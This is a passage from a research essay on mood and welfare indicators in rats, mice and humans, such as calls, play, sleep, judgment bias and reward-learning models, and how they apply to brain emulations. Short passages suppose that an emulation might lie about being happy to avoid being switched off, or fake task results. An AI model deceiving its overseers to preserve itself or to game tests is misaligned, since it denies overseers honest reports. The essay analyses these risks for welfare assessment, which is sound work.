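The evidence most relevant to mood comes from stress that lasts for weeks. *Stress-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalization in Laboratory Rats and Mice* (Venkatraman, Bretl and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 148 studies, four of which exposed rats to varied stressors for four to six weeks. In all four, 50-kilohertz calls became less frequent and 22-kilohertz calls more frequent. A general loss of arousal should have reduced both, so the change probably reflects valence, though four studies is a small sample.

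Rats from the Flinders Sensitive Line, which researchers use as a model of depression, don't fit this pattern. In *Ultrasonic vocalisations in the Flinders Sensitive Line rat*, Kai, Parada Iglesias and colleagues (2025) studied 74 young rats of three strains. They tickled some and lightly touched others every day for six weeks. The tickled Flinders rats generally made more 50-kilohertz calls than the tickled rats of the other strains. Kai and colleagues conclude that the line is unusually sensitive to reward and is a poor model of anhedonia. That may be right, since earlier tests of anhedonia in these rats gave mixed results. But the data would look the same if the rats were depressed and tickling calls were a poor measure of depression.

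Calls also affect the rats that hear them. Bartsoen, Vloeberghs and colleagues (2026), in *Positive emotional contagion by laughter-like 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, played recorded calls to 24 rats, and later to another 32, and measured how hard they flinched at a sudden noise. Rats normally flinch harder when afraid and less when feeling pleasure. The 50-kilohertz calls clearly weakened the flinch in both experiments, but the 22-kilohertz calls did not strengthen it. This supports a link between 50-kilohertz calls and positive valence, although the flinch shows the state of the listener rather than the caller.

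Mouse calls are harder to interpret than rat calls. According to *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* (2019), no frequency or pattern clearly separates good states from bad ones in mice. *Contextual Modulation of Vocal Behavior in Mouse* (2016) identifies one candidate, a call at about 12 kilohertz that mice make mainly when someone restrains them. Paul and Mendl conclude that the rate and pitch of calls track arousal in many mammals, but that signs of valence differ between species. Researchers therefore can't apply the rules for rat calls to an emulated mouse.

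### Why more play can follow hardship

Animals tend to play when they are well fed and safe. Play uses energy and can usually wait, so a hungry or threatened animal can give it up. *Milk allowance affects play responsiveness in calves*, from July 2026, says that although stress tends to suppress play, the best way to use play as a welfare indicator "is not yet clear".

One reason is that hardship sometimes increases play. Faunalytics' *Animal Play And Animal Welfare* summarizes a review that found more play when parents gave less care, and after a period of deprivation. In *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (2023), experimenters kept some young rats alone for a week and separated others from a sibling with a barrier. Both groups then played more than normally housed rats had in the laboratory's earlier work. Comparisons across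 experiments are risky, but in this one the rats kept alone also played more than those separated by a barrier (p = 0.026).

*Evaluation of the Effects of Enlarged Housing on Social Play* (2025) isolated each rat for two and a half hours before a 15-minute play session, because rats taken straight from a shared cage might have played too little to measure.

A burst of play after isolation is a response to having been deprived of play. The rat may well enjoy it, but that doesn't mean the preceding week was good. The amount of play therefore indicates mood only if the observer also knows how much opportunity the rat has recently had to play. Play also depends on arousal. *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play* (2024) suggests that a fall in noradrenaline may reduce play, so a calm, contented rat might play little.

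### Sleep after stress

Depressed people often enter REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, sooner than other people. Many also get less deep sleep and wake too early. Rats can show similar changes in REM sleep after weeks of stress, and their sleep may become more broken, but the results vary with the strain and the kind of stress. Kai and colleagues mention that Flinders rats have more REM sleep than normal even without being put under stress.

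The total amount of sleep is less useful. MacLellan, Nazal and colleagues (2022), in *Waking inactivity as a welfare indicator in laboratory mice*, studied females of three strains. In one strain, mice that spent more time lying awake and motionless also slept more, and the researchers treated the extra sleep as a sign of depression. But doctors count both sleeping too much and sleeping too little as symptoms, so almost any disturbance in the amount of sleep would support the diagnosis.

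Sleep is also a direct measure of arousal, so an animal may sleep badly because of noise, pain or excitement. The main reason to connect sleep with valence is that stressed rats sleep much as depressed people do. Drug effects add little support, since many antidepressants suppress REM sleep even in people who aren't depressed.

### A mouse lying still with its eyes open

Some laboratory mice spend part of their active hours lying still with their eyes open. Trevarthen, Davy and colleagues (2025), in *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice*, counted a mouse as inactive but awake if it kept its eyes open and didn't move for at least 15 seconds. They housed 62 female mice in pairs, some in small cages with a few basic items and others in larger cages with running wheels, hammocks, ladders and shelters. They checked each mouse 288 times over three weeks. Mice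 in the sparse cages were inactive but awake on 2.2 percent of the checks when they were visible, and mice in the furnished cages on 0.9 percent. The effect size was 0.81, compared with an average of 0.20 for judgment bias tests.

Half of the mice then moved to the other kind of cage. Over the next three weeks, waking inactivity rose more in mice that lost their furnishings than in mice that gained them (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the mice that stayed in the same conditions.

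Furnishings may not explain the whole difference. The experimenters lifted mice from the sparse cages by the tail and mice from the furnished cages in a tunnel, which is less stressful. They also cleaned the sparse cages every week and the furnished ones only every four weeks. If waking inactivity reflects mood, handling should affect it too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the hammocks and wheels. In this experiment, brown DBA/2 mice tended to be more inactive than black C57 mice, but two earlier studies had found the reverse.

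The evidence that waking inactivity reflects valence is indirect. Mice prefer furnished cages, and *An exploration of the postural, location- and social contact- related sub-characteristics* (Trevarthen, Resasco and colleagues, 2024) reports that the antidepressant venlafaxine reduces waking inactivity. MacLellan and colleagues confirmed that it goes with more floating in the forced swim test, but this adds little because floating is hard to interpret. A mouse with nothing to do may also be bored or resting rather than depressed.

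Nest quality is another clue to a mouse's condition. Mice shred paper or cotton to build nests, and an observer can score the result the next morning. Sick or injured mice often build poor nests, but healthy mice also build less when the room is warm.

Software can record far more than an observer with a checklist. MoSeq, a program from Sandeep Robert Datta's laboratory at Harvard, divides a mouse's movement into units of a few hundred milliseconds, such as a turn, a rear or a pause, and tracks the order in which they occur. It identifies the units from video, so nobody has to define them beforehand. This makes it good at detecting that something about a mouse has changed. But like software that reads facial expressions, it can't determine by itself whether the change is good or bad.

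### Silence, solitude and sleeplessness in an emulation

Operators could log everything an emulation does without handling it or entering its cage. Trevarthen's observers checked each mouse 288 times, for a few seconds each time. At the average rates, a mouse in a sparse cage was inactive but awake on about six of those checks, and a mouse in a furnished cage on two or three. A complete record of a 12-hour active period would show about 16 minutes of this behavior in a sparse cage and six or seven in a furnished one, and each mouse's total would depend much less on when someone looked.

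But an indicator can be missing because part of the emulation is missing. A rat calls by forcing a jet of air through its larynx as it breathes out. Without a larynx and lungs, or a good substitute, an emulated rat is silent whatever its mood. Operators could instead record the motor neurons that control breathing and the larynx, but other emulated rats would still hear no calls.

The virtual cage's audio sampling rate also limits which calls operators can detect. Music software commonly uses 44,100 samples per second, which can't represent sounds above about 22 kilohertz. A virtual cage built at that rate would keep the lowest distress calls but lose every 50-kilohertz call, so operators who relied on its sound would miss these signs of positive mood. Sundarakrishnan and Clarke recorded real rats at 250,000 samples per second.

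Being unable to call could also disrupt play. *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization* (2021) reports that meetings between unfamiliar adult males are more likely to become aggressive if one of them can't call. Emulated rats might therefore fight because they have no larynx to call with, and an observer might mistake the fights for a sign of bad mood.

Play usually requires a companion running at the same speed. This would normally be a second emulation, whose welfare matters as much as the first one's. A virtual hand might be enough for some purposes, since rats play with human hands, but not every rat likes tickling. Researchers would not need to isolate the emulation first, because the software could record play whenever it happened.

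Sleep depends on chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out. While an animal is awake, substances that promote sleep build up in its brain, including adenosine, which also makes zebrafish larvae stop swimming. A daily clock also influences when the animal sleeps. An emulation without these processes might hardly sleep, and operators could mistake a modeling error for the insomnia of depression.

The error could still harm the emulation. Sleep loss impairs learning and mood in people, and rats kept awake continuously die within weeks. An emulation has no body to die in the same way, but it might stay exhausted indefinitely if the pressure to sleep builds up and the mechanism that starts sleep is missing. Pausing the program wouldn't help, because the emulation would resume as tired as before. An emulation with no sleep pressure might feel fine, but its memory could deteriorate, since sleep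 helps animals retain what they have learned. Engineers should get sleep working before they run an emulation for long.

Waking inactivity is weak evidence of negative mood in an empty virtual room, where even a healthy mouse would have nothing to do. But operators should not dismiss it as an artifact, because the room may be making the emulation miserable. They can add shelter, bedding and things to climb, and see whether the inactivity declines over the following weeks. Nesting material is hard to simulate, because the paper has to tear, bend and keep a mouse warm.

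### Recording the animal before the scan

Individual animals differ so much in how often they call that an average for the species can mislead. Sundarakrishnan and Clarke recorded 24 unstressed male rats in 12 sessions over 24 days. Some rats made hundreds of 50-kilohertz calls in 20 minutes, while others sometimes made almost none. Each rat was fairly consistent in how much it called and in its mix of trills and flat calls, and the differences between rats persisted when recording resumed three months later. A low call rate in an emulation may therefore reflect the rat it was copied from rather than a negative mood.

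The best comparison is with the animal whose brain the engineers scanned. Suppose rats average five calls a minute, with a standard deviation of four between individuals. One rat usually makes 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5 from day to day. If its emulation makes five, it looks perfectly ordinary for a rat. Compared with its own past, its score is

(5 − 10) / 1.5 ≈ −3.3,

or 3.3 standard deviations below normal. Either its mood or its body has changed.

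Researchers would build a baseline by recording the animal's calls, play, sleep and movements for several weeks before the scan, ideally with its usual companions. The emulation would then need a virtual copy of the same cage. A difference from the baseline that appears as soon as the emulation starts probably comes from a modeling fault or the shock of new surroundings. If the emulation matches its baseline for a week and then gradually stops playing, declining mood is a more plausible explanation.

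Baselines will work better for some animals than others. Kai and colleagues found that the number of calls a Flinders rat made on one day did not predict how many it made on later days. Age also matters, because trills made up a smaller share of the calls of Sundarakrishnan and Clarke's rats after the three-month gap.

A baseline also reflects the animal's mood during recording. If a mouse spent its last weeks alone in a bare cage, an emulation might match its record perfectly and be as miserable as the mouse was. Researchers should give the animal a good home well before recording begins and keep recording until the scan, because the emulation will start from the animal's final state rather than its average one.

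## Mood and reward tasks for human emulations

Unlike a rat or mouse, a human emulation could say how it feels. Its operators would probably start by asking it, perhaps with the questionnaires that doctors give to patients. The claims below about how an emulation would answer or perform are inferences from living people.

### When asking is not enough

Self-report has problems even in people. *Approach–Avoidance Conflict Paradigms in Animal and Human Studies of Anxiety*, a 2025 review, mentions recall errors and the wish to give socially acceptable answers.

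If an emulation's language areas work badly, it may say the wrong words, as some people do after a stroke. It may also speak fluently but fail to notice its own mood, if the circuits that people use for this are faulty.

An emulation may also have a reason to lie about its mood. If it expects its operators to switch it off for being unhappy, it will be tempted to say that it is happy. A promise not to switch it off may not help, since the emulation can't check whether the operators mean it.

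The operators may also have tampered with its answers. If they adjust an emulation until it stops complaining, they may have removed the complaints without relieving the misery. More simply, they could rerun an interview from the same snapshot until the emulation says it is content. If it says it is unhappy in 70 percent of runs, they will need three or four runs on average to get the recording they want. Anyone who relies on such an interview should ask to see all the runs.

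Even an honest answer can mislead if the question only suits someone with a normal body. On the PHQ-8, a common depression questionnaire, people rate how often eight problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, scoring each from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. Three of the questions are about sleep, tiredness and appetite. An emulation with badly modeled sleep and hunger could score 9 on those three while being in a good mood.

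Behavioral tasks can help when something distorts an emulation's self-reports but not its behavior. But researchers validate these tasks in people largely by comparing the results with self-reports, so there is no reason to consider the tasks more accurate than an honest self-report.

### A rat test for people

Aylward, Hales and colleagues (2019), in *Translating a rodent measure of negative bias into humans*, adapted a two-reward judgment bias test from rats. Participants heard a high or a low tone and pressed one of two keys. The correct key earned £4 after one tone and £1 after the other. A wrong or late answer earned nothing and led to a delay of a few seconds. After 20 practice trials, the experimenters added a tone halfway between the two. The £4 key was correct for a random half of these middle tones, and the £1 key for the rest. The main task had 120 trials, 40 of them with the middle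 tone, and took five to ten minutes.

The experimenters compared 47 people without psychiatric symptoms with 30 unmedicated people who met the criteria for a mood or anxiety disorder. Both groups were over 93 percent accurate on the trained tones. After the middle tone, people without symptoms pressed the £4 key 53 percent of the time, and people with symptoms pressed it 42 percent. The effect size was 0.73, far above the average of 0.20 in animals.

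A person who only wants to earn as much as possible should always press the £4 key after the middle tone, because it pays £2 on average and the £1 key pays 50 pence. Aylward and colleagues instead describe pressing each key half the time as optimal. Participants had conflicting instructions, to maximize their earnings and to choose the key for the closest tone. Someone who works out the average payoffs will therefore look optimistic in any mood. This may be why people with higher IQ scores made more optimistic choices in a later online version. An emulation that is good at arithmetic could unintentionally hide a low mood in the same way.

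### How well the score tracks mood

Aylward's team also tested whether brief anxiety has the same effect. Forty-seven people without symptoms did the task while the screen color signaled whether they might get an electric shock. They rated their anxiety at 4.9 out of 10 under threat and 1.6 when safe. They chose the £4 key slightly less often under threat, but the difference was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.28, p = 0.06).

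Aylward and colleagues suggest that the task may respond more to lasting symptoms than to passing anxiety, which would be ideal in a mood test. But the result is too close to significance to show that. Nearly all the participants had also done the task once before without any threat, and familiarity may have weakened the effect.

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness*, tested 136 students in Beijing with tones that predicted winning or losing one yuan. Some first watched a sad four-minute film clip in which a mother has to choose which of her children to save after an earthquake. They judged the middle tone more negatively than students who had watched a calm documentary, and about as negatively as students who already had depressive symptoms. If this is right, a low score may reflect the last few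 minutes rather than a lasting mood. But Lin and colleagues recruited 53 of the students only after reviewers had commented, and adding participants then makes a chance finding more likely.

The link with depression is much weaker in larger samples. In *Association Between a Directly Translated Cognitive Measure of Negative Bias*, Daniel-Watanabe, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022) gave 990 people an online version with tilted lines instead of tones. People with higher depression scores made fewer optimistic choices, but the correlation was only −0.13, so the scores accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in choices. Even when the researchers compared the 170 people with severe symptoms with the 197 who had almost none, the effect size was 0.3.

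Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, preregistered their study and tested 516 people with striped patches that had a barely perceptible tilt to one side. Higher anxiety and higher depression were each associated with slightly fewer optimistic choices. They estimated that the share of optimistic choices would be about 6 percentage points lower at the highest possible anxiety score than at the lowest, compared with a 7-point difference between men and women. People who described themselves as pessimists did not choose more pessimistically, which suggests that "pessimism" is a poor name for what the task measures.

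Two smaller studies did not find the expected link between better mood and optimism. In *Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect* (2021), Neville, Dayan and colleagues asked 39 students to hold down a key if they wanted to gamble money on an unclear pattern of moving dots. Students who felt worse tended to gamble more, the opposite of the prediction (p = 0.06). The same group replaced the money with apple juice and cold salty tea in *Using Primary Reinforcement to Enhance Translatability* (2021). Among 33 people, those who felt better were no more optimistic.

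Davidson and colleagues suggest that the task may work better in people who are ill enough for a diagnosis than in the general public. Alternatively, Aylward's small sample may have exaggerated the effect. A large study of diagnosed patients could settle this, but Sabherwal and colleagues say that nobody has validated the task in people with depression specifically, since Aylward's patients had a mixture of disorders. Davidson and colleagues add that if the link is weak even in people, who can report their moods, researchers should be careful about what they infer from the test in animals. The same caution would apply to emulated animals.

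Response times give some indication of how the bias arises. In a drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, one for each key. If mood is a prior expectation, low mood should make people start closer to the pessimistic threshold. Both Aylward's and Davidson's groups found that the starting point was unrelated to symptoms, but that the evidence moved more toward the pessimistic key. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of Paul and Mendl's account, because the rate of movement in Davidson's data had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of optimistic choices, so the model mostly redescribed those choices.

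### Which face pays better

Diego Pizzagalli and colleagues developed the probabilistic reward task, which measures how much rewards influence a person's choices. The task uses two cues that are hard to tell apart, rather than an ambiguous cue between two trained ones.

1. A cartoon face appears with either a long or a short mouth. The two lengths are very similar.
2. The participant presses one of two keys to say which mouth it was.
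3. Some correct answers earn a reward. One mouth, the "rich" one, pays for about 75 percent of correct answers, and the other, the "lean" one, for about 25 percent.
4. The other trials bring no feedback, and nobody tells the participant that one mouth pays better.

Healthy people gradually come to choose the rich mouth when they are unsure. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, which reanalyzed 392 sessions of the task, gives the usual measure of this tendency:

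response bias = ½ log [(rich correct × lean incorrect) / (rich incorrect × lean correct)].

Suppose a person sees each mouth 100 times and identifies the rich one correctly 85 times and the lean one 70 times. The fraction is (85 × 30) / (15 × 70), or about 2.43, and half its base-10 logarithm is 0.19. Someone who gets 78 right for each mouth is about as accurate overall but has a bias of zero. (Natural logarithms would turn 0.19 into 0.44, so scores are comparable only if they use the same base.)

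Sabherwal and colleagues report that people with depression develop a weaker bias than healthy people. The task therefore has better support in depressed patients than the judgment bias task does. It is less clear whether depressed people learn more slowly or care less about the reward, and researchers try to find out by fitting learning models.

Rats can do a version in which they distinguish a long tone from a short one. *Empirical validation of a touchscreen probabilistic reward task in rats* reports that a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, weakened rats' bias, as it does in people. Amphetamine strengthened it. Rats that had lost fights with other rats had a weaker bias than unstressed rats, and a second laboratory replicated both the drug and stress effects. Such agreement between rats and people is unusual among the tests for low mood.

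### A hundred presses with the little finger

Michael Treadway and colleagues designed the best-known human effort task. In the easy option, a person presses a button 30 times in seven seconds with the index finger of the dominant hand, for a chance to win $1. In the hard option, the person presses it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand, for a chance to win between $1.24 and $4.30. Before choosing, the person sees the amount and the chance of winning, which is 12, 50 or 88 percent. If the chance is 50 percent and the hard option pays $3, it is worth $1 more on average than the easy option.

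People who report more anhedonia choose the hard option less often. But Slaney and colleagues found no difference between people with high and low anhedonia in how hard they pushed a joystick for rewards. Sabherwal and colleagues take this to mean that the button task is the better tool. It could also mean that the link with anhedonia is fragile.

They also say that nobody has validated the button task in depressed patients. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence, cited in a 2023 primer by Neville, Mendl and colleagues, that effort deters depressed people more than others. Better evidence comes from a task in which the effort is mental. A person can choose to remember one position on a grid for one point, or up to five positions for up to eight points. Depressed patients were as accurate as healthy people but chose the harder versions less often at every level of effort and reward. They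 also rated the task as more mentally, but not physically, demanding than healthy people did.

The mental task would probably suit an emulation better. Both options in Treadway's task require between four and five presses a second, so the hard one is hard mainly because it lasts longer and uses a weak finger. An emulation whose virtual fingers are all equally strong and never tire will seem highly motivated.

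### Why a group difference cannot diagnose one person

Aylward's two groups differed clearly on average, but many individual scores overlapped. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of people with symptoms and 37 percent of people without them fall below a cutoff halfway between the averages, at 47.5 percent. If 20 people in a hundred have symptoms, the test flags 13 of those 20 and 30 of the other 80, so most of the people it flags have no symptoms.

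A good score is equally weak evidence against low mood. Suppose an emulation says it is miserable, and its operators are 90 percent sure it is telling the truth. If it then scores above the cutoff, they should still be 83 percent sure, because 35 percent of people with symptoms score above the cutoff, compared with 63 percent of those without.

Part of the overlap is due to chance. With 40 middle tones, a person who would choose the £4 key half the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. Reliability measures how much such noise affects scores. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues report a split-half reliability of 0.92, meaning that people's scores on one half of the ambiguous trials closely matched their scores on the other half.

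Agreement between the two halves is only limited reassurance, because both came from one sitting. The halves would also agree if people habitually favored one key, as Davidson and colleagues found many did in a pilot. Test-retest reliability, the correlation between scores from separate days, would be more informative, but Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. Behavioral tasks often have low test-retest reliability, partly because researchers designed many of them to produce differences between groups, not to rank individuals.

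If the test-retest reliability is *r* and scores vary between people with standard deviation *s*, the smallest change between two sessions that is unlikely to be chance is

1.96 × √2 × *s* × √(1 − *r*).

In Aylward's group without symptoms, *s* was 17 percentage points. One person's score would have to fall by 26 points if *r* = 0.7, or by 15 if *r* = 0.9, before anyone could be confident that it had really changed. The average difference between people with and without symptoms was only 11 points.

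### Giving the tasks to an emulation

An emulation could repeat the judgment bias task many times from a snapshot, which would remove most of the chance error within a session but not the variation between good and bad days.

As with a scanned rat, the best comparison is with the individual's own earlier scores, since age, sex and IQ can all affect the results and published averages come from people with bodies. The person should do each task on several days before the scan, using the same screen and keys that engineers will later simulate. Aylward's task counts late answers as wrong, so a delay between the emulated brain and its virtual hand could look like poor concentration. A person who agrees to a brain scan may be seriously ill, so an improvement on their pre-scan scores would not prove that the emulation is happy.

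Money may mean nothing to an emulation that can't spend it, in which case its scores on tasks with money rewards wouldn't reflect its mood. In the judgment bias task, an emulation indifferent to money might guess after the middle tone and score 50 percent, close to the average for healthy people. In the probabilistic reward task, it would have no reason to favor the rich mouth, so its bias would be near zero and it would look depressed.

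Operators could offer rewards other than money. *Humans Integrate Monetary and Liquid Incentives to Motivate Cognitive Task Performance* reports that people earned rewards on 75 percent of trials when feedback came with juice, 70 percent with a neutral liquid and 60 percent with salt water. Juice would require a working virtual mouth and probably some thirst. An emulation might care more about music or a call with a friend, and operators could ask it to rank such rewards before the test. Changing the reward would make its scores harder to compare with those of people who played for money, so the person should take the test with the same rewards before being scanned.

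An emulation that knows what a task is for could also fake the result, for example by pressing the £4 key to seem happy. The probabilistic reward task is harder to fake because participants don't know at first which mouth is rewarded more, but an emulation that had read about the task could look for the pattern.

These tasks are a small burden on the subject compared with the animal tests. Parker's rats needed weeks of training, and other laboratories keep their animals hungry throughout. A person learns Aylward's version from a few sentences and 20 practice trials. Ten minutes of testing would take only 20 hours to run, even at the Fudan simulation's speed. Measuring the mood an emulation already has does not require the threat of shock or the sad film used in experiments on mood.

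Operators can also ask a human emulation for consent. Pike, Lowther and Robinson (2021), in *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, contrast human volunteers with laboratory animals, which spend their whole lives in research. In Davidson's study, 20 of the 540 people recruited withdrew. An emulation's agreement means little unless it can also withdraw without fearing what its operators will do next. They should also tell it how many times they plan to run the test, because agreeing to one ten-minute run does not cover the further 64 hours of testing it would go through if they restored it 385 times.

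## Reading anhedonia from model parameters and neural activity

Someone who rarely picks the better-paying key may care less about the reward, learn slowly or press at random. Researchers in computational psychiatry try to tell these causes apart using a model of how people learn and choose. They find the model settings (called parameters) that best predict each person's choices, then compare them between groups, such as depressed and healthy people.

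### A learning rule and a choice rule

Most of these models combine two rules, which *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* sets out. With a term for how much the person values rewards, the learning rule is

new value = old value + *α* × (*ρr* − old value).

Here *r* is the size of the reward, and *ρ* is reward sensitivity, or how much a reward of that size is worth to the person. The part in parentheses is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate, *α*, determines how far each error moves the value.

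Suppose *r* and *ρ* are both 1, *α* is 0.2, and the person expects nothing at first. The first reward produces an error of 1 and raises the value to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises it to 0.36. If the rewards continue, the value approaches 1. Halving *ρ* would halve that limit, whereas halving *α* would only slow the approach. These two changes are hard to tell apart over a few trials, but easier over many.

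The choice rule turns values into probabilities. The chance of choosing option A over option B is

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ))),

where *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ are the learned values of the two options, and *β* is choice consistency, which most papers call inverse temperature. A person with a *β* of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high *β* nearly always takes the option with the higher value.

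Changes in *ρ* and *β* can exactly offset each other. In this example, option A gives a reward 80 percent of the time and option B gives one 30 percent of the time.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sensitivity (*ρ*) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choice consistency (*β*) | 4 | 8 |
| Learned value of A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Learned value of B | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Chance of choosing A | 88 percent | 88 percent |

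The second person values each reward half as much, but we could not tell this from any number of their choices. If both people start by expecting nothing, the model predicts the same choices throughout learning too, because halving *ρ* halves every value and doubling *β* cancels this. Statisticians call the two parameters non-identifiable. Many researchers fix one of them at 1. Some then call the other reward sensitivity and some call it inverse temperature, so papers that report different parameters may have measured the same thing.

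### Does anhedonia lower reward sensitivity?

In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (2013), Quentin Huys and colleagues fitted a reinforcement-learning model to six sets of data from the probabilistic reward task, in which one of two similar cues is rewarded more often. People who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple tests), but their learning rates did not differ. A difference in reward sensitivity also explained depressed people's choices better than a difference in learning rate. A low dose of the dopamine drug pramipexole mainly lowered the learning rate.

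These results are weaker than they sound. When Huys and colleagues compared depressed and healthy people as groups, neither explanation was clearly better than assuming no difference between them. They also acknowledge that what looks like low reward sensitivity could instead be inconsistent choice.

*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 studies of 3,085 people, including the one by Huys. No parameter was reported in all 27 studies. In the 19 that reported choice consistency, patients were less consistent than controls by 0.22 standard deviations. Learning rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

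They then made the studies comparable by using each participant's parameters to simulate choices on five new tasks and fitting the same set of models to all the simulated choices. This time consistency hardly differed. Instead, patients learned 0.11 standard deviations faster from punishment and 0.02 standard deviations slower from reward.

Pike and Robinson's 95 percent interval for the punishment result, 0.107 to 0.108, is far too narrow because their statistical tests treat millions of simulated results as data. With 3,085 real people, the interval could hardly be narrower than about 0.04 to 0.18. By the same calculation, the difference in learning from reward could easily be zero. Their simulation method also recovered differences in sensitivity poorly, so finding no such difference is not strong evidence against Huys.

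The two analyses also differed in their participants and tasks. Huys used data from a single task without punishments, so he could not have detected faster learning from punishment. Pike and Robinson combined data from people with depression, anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress, which may affect learning differently. Because reward sensitivity and choice consistency are interchangeable in these models, the lower consistency in Pike and Robinson's first analysis may be the same effect that Huys called lower reward sensitivity.

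Later studies have not settled the question. Pulcu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity*, gave 119 people a task in which every choice both won and lost money. The 40 who were currently depressed were less sensitive to both wins and losses than people who had recovered or had never been depressed, and their learning rate was normal. This agrees with Huys, but the depressed people's sensitivity was unrelated to how much anhedonia they reported. Choosing less consistently would weaken the influence of both wins and losses, so it explains the result at least as well as a loss of pleasure does.

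In *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025) had 155 young people learn which shapes led to photographs of puppies rather than adult dogs. Those with more anhedonia learned less well and chose more randomly. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* found that depressed participants with more anhedonia learned more slowly from rewards but were more sensitive to them, which is nearly the reverse of Huys's result.

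The choice of model may explain some of the disagreement. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations About the Statistics* used a model in which people also estimate how changeable their surroundings are, and those with more anhedonia expected less change. People who expect little change should pay less attention to any single outcome, which could look like a low learning rate in a simpler model.

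Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*. They screened 1,000 people online and compared 111 who reported a lot of anhedonia with 95 who reported very little. The two groups did not differ in learning rates or sensitivities, and the data were three to six times as likely if the groups were the same as if they were different. People recruited online may have milder problems than patients, so this doesn't rule out an effect in severe depression.

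In a preliminary experiment, 111 people did both this task and a similar one with four options instead of three. Their reward sensitivities in the two tasks correlated at only 0.52. A parameter that changes this much between two similar tasks is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular person or emulation has anhedonia.

### How rats reach a pessimistic choice

Response times provide some of the information that choices lack. Hales, Robinson and Houghton (2016), in *Diffusion Modelling Reveals the Decision Making Processes Underlying Negative Judgement Bias*, trained rats on a two-reward judgment bias task. A correct press earned four pellets on one lever and one on the other. They fitted a drift-diffusion model, with a threshold for each lever, to the rats' responses to a tone halfway between the two trained tones.

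Both doses of an anxiety-causing drug made ten rats choose the four-pellet lever less often after the middle tone. The higher dose raised the threshold of evidence the rats needed before pressing that lever. The lower dose did not change that threshold but made the evidence drift toward the one-pellet lever. The drug therefore seemed to cause the same behavior in two different ways, though with so few rats the difference between the doses may be due to chance.

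Three weeks of isolation and daily restraint also moved the four-pellet threshold farther away, but that comparison had only five rats in each group. A single 15-minute restraint had no effect. But in people, Aylward's and Davidson's groups linked symptoms to the drift of the evidence, so it is unclear which parameter researchers should watch for signs of low mood.

Even with response times, not every parameter can be identified. Doubling the drift, the thresholds and the noise together leaves the predicted choices and times unchanged, so researchers have to set one of them to an arbitrary value. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, for example, sets the noise to 1.

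More surprisingly, Neville, King and colleagues (2020) found in *Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task* that rats took more risks after receiving air puffs than after receiving sugar. The air puffs should have made them more cautious if bad experiences make rats expect more of the same. The researchers taught the rats to keep their noses in a trough when one tone signalled sugar and to pull out when another signalled a puff of air. Before each test, the rats spent time in a different box, where they received sugar pellets or air puffs, or heard recordings of other rats' calls. The recordings made no clear difference to the rats' choices.

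According to the model, the air puffs made the rats give more weight to sugar relative to punishment. In a separate task, rats pressed a lever for sugar 174 times after frequent punishers and 159 times after frequent rewards. Fullness probably doesn't explain the difference, since the rats got at most 36 pellets and can eat 50 in five minutes. Neville and colleagues suggest that a bad experience can make rewards more valuable, or that the rats were relieved to leave the box with the air puffs. The short unpleasant experience did not produce anything like anhedonia.

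The original paper also reported that giving the rats sugar beforehand biased them toward the safe response, apart from any change in how they valued the outcomes. *Author Correction* (Neville, King and colleagues, 2021) reports that the models had been compared incorrectly. In the corrected comparison, the best model has no bias term, and the full model scores 106 points worse; a difference of 10 usually counts as strong evidence. The researchers kept the full model to give a more complete picture, but the bias result now deserves little weight. The change in how the rats valued sugar is better supported, because the best model includes a term for it and the lever-pressing results agree.

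Models can also reveal effects that cancel out in people's choices. The 2023 primer by Neville and colleagues describes an experiment in which an unpleasant room made people more pessimistic but also led them to give more weight to wins. Their choices looked the same as those of people in a pleasant room, and the difference appeared only when the choices were modelled.

### Measuring values inside an emulation

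Researchers could look for signs of anhedonia in an emulation's simulated neurons instead of relying only on its choices. Nobody has tried this, so the rest of this section is inference from living brains.

In living animals, brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons are roughly proportional to the prediction error. Suppose an emulation's burst equals *k* times the error. If a drop of sugar is a complete surprise, the expected value is zero and the burst is *kρr*, where *ρ* is reward sensitivity and *r* is the size of the drop. Choice consistency doesn't affect this burst, because the emulation hasn't chosen anything. If the burst halves while *k* and *r* stay the same, *ρ* must have halved.

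Examining the bursts and behavior together would distinguish causes that look the same in either one alone. The table uses the first person's settings from the earlier example and assumes that the dopamine signal drives learning.

| Change in the emulation | Burst after surprise sugar (extra spikes per second) | Speed of learning | Final choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Normal | 88 percent |
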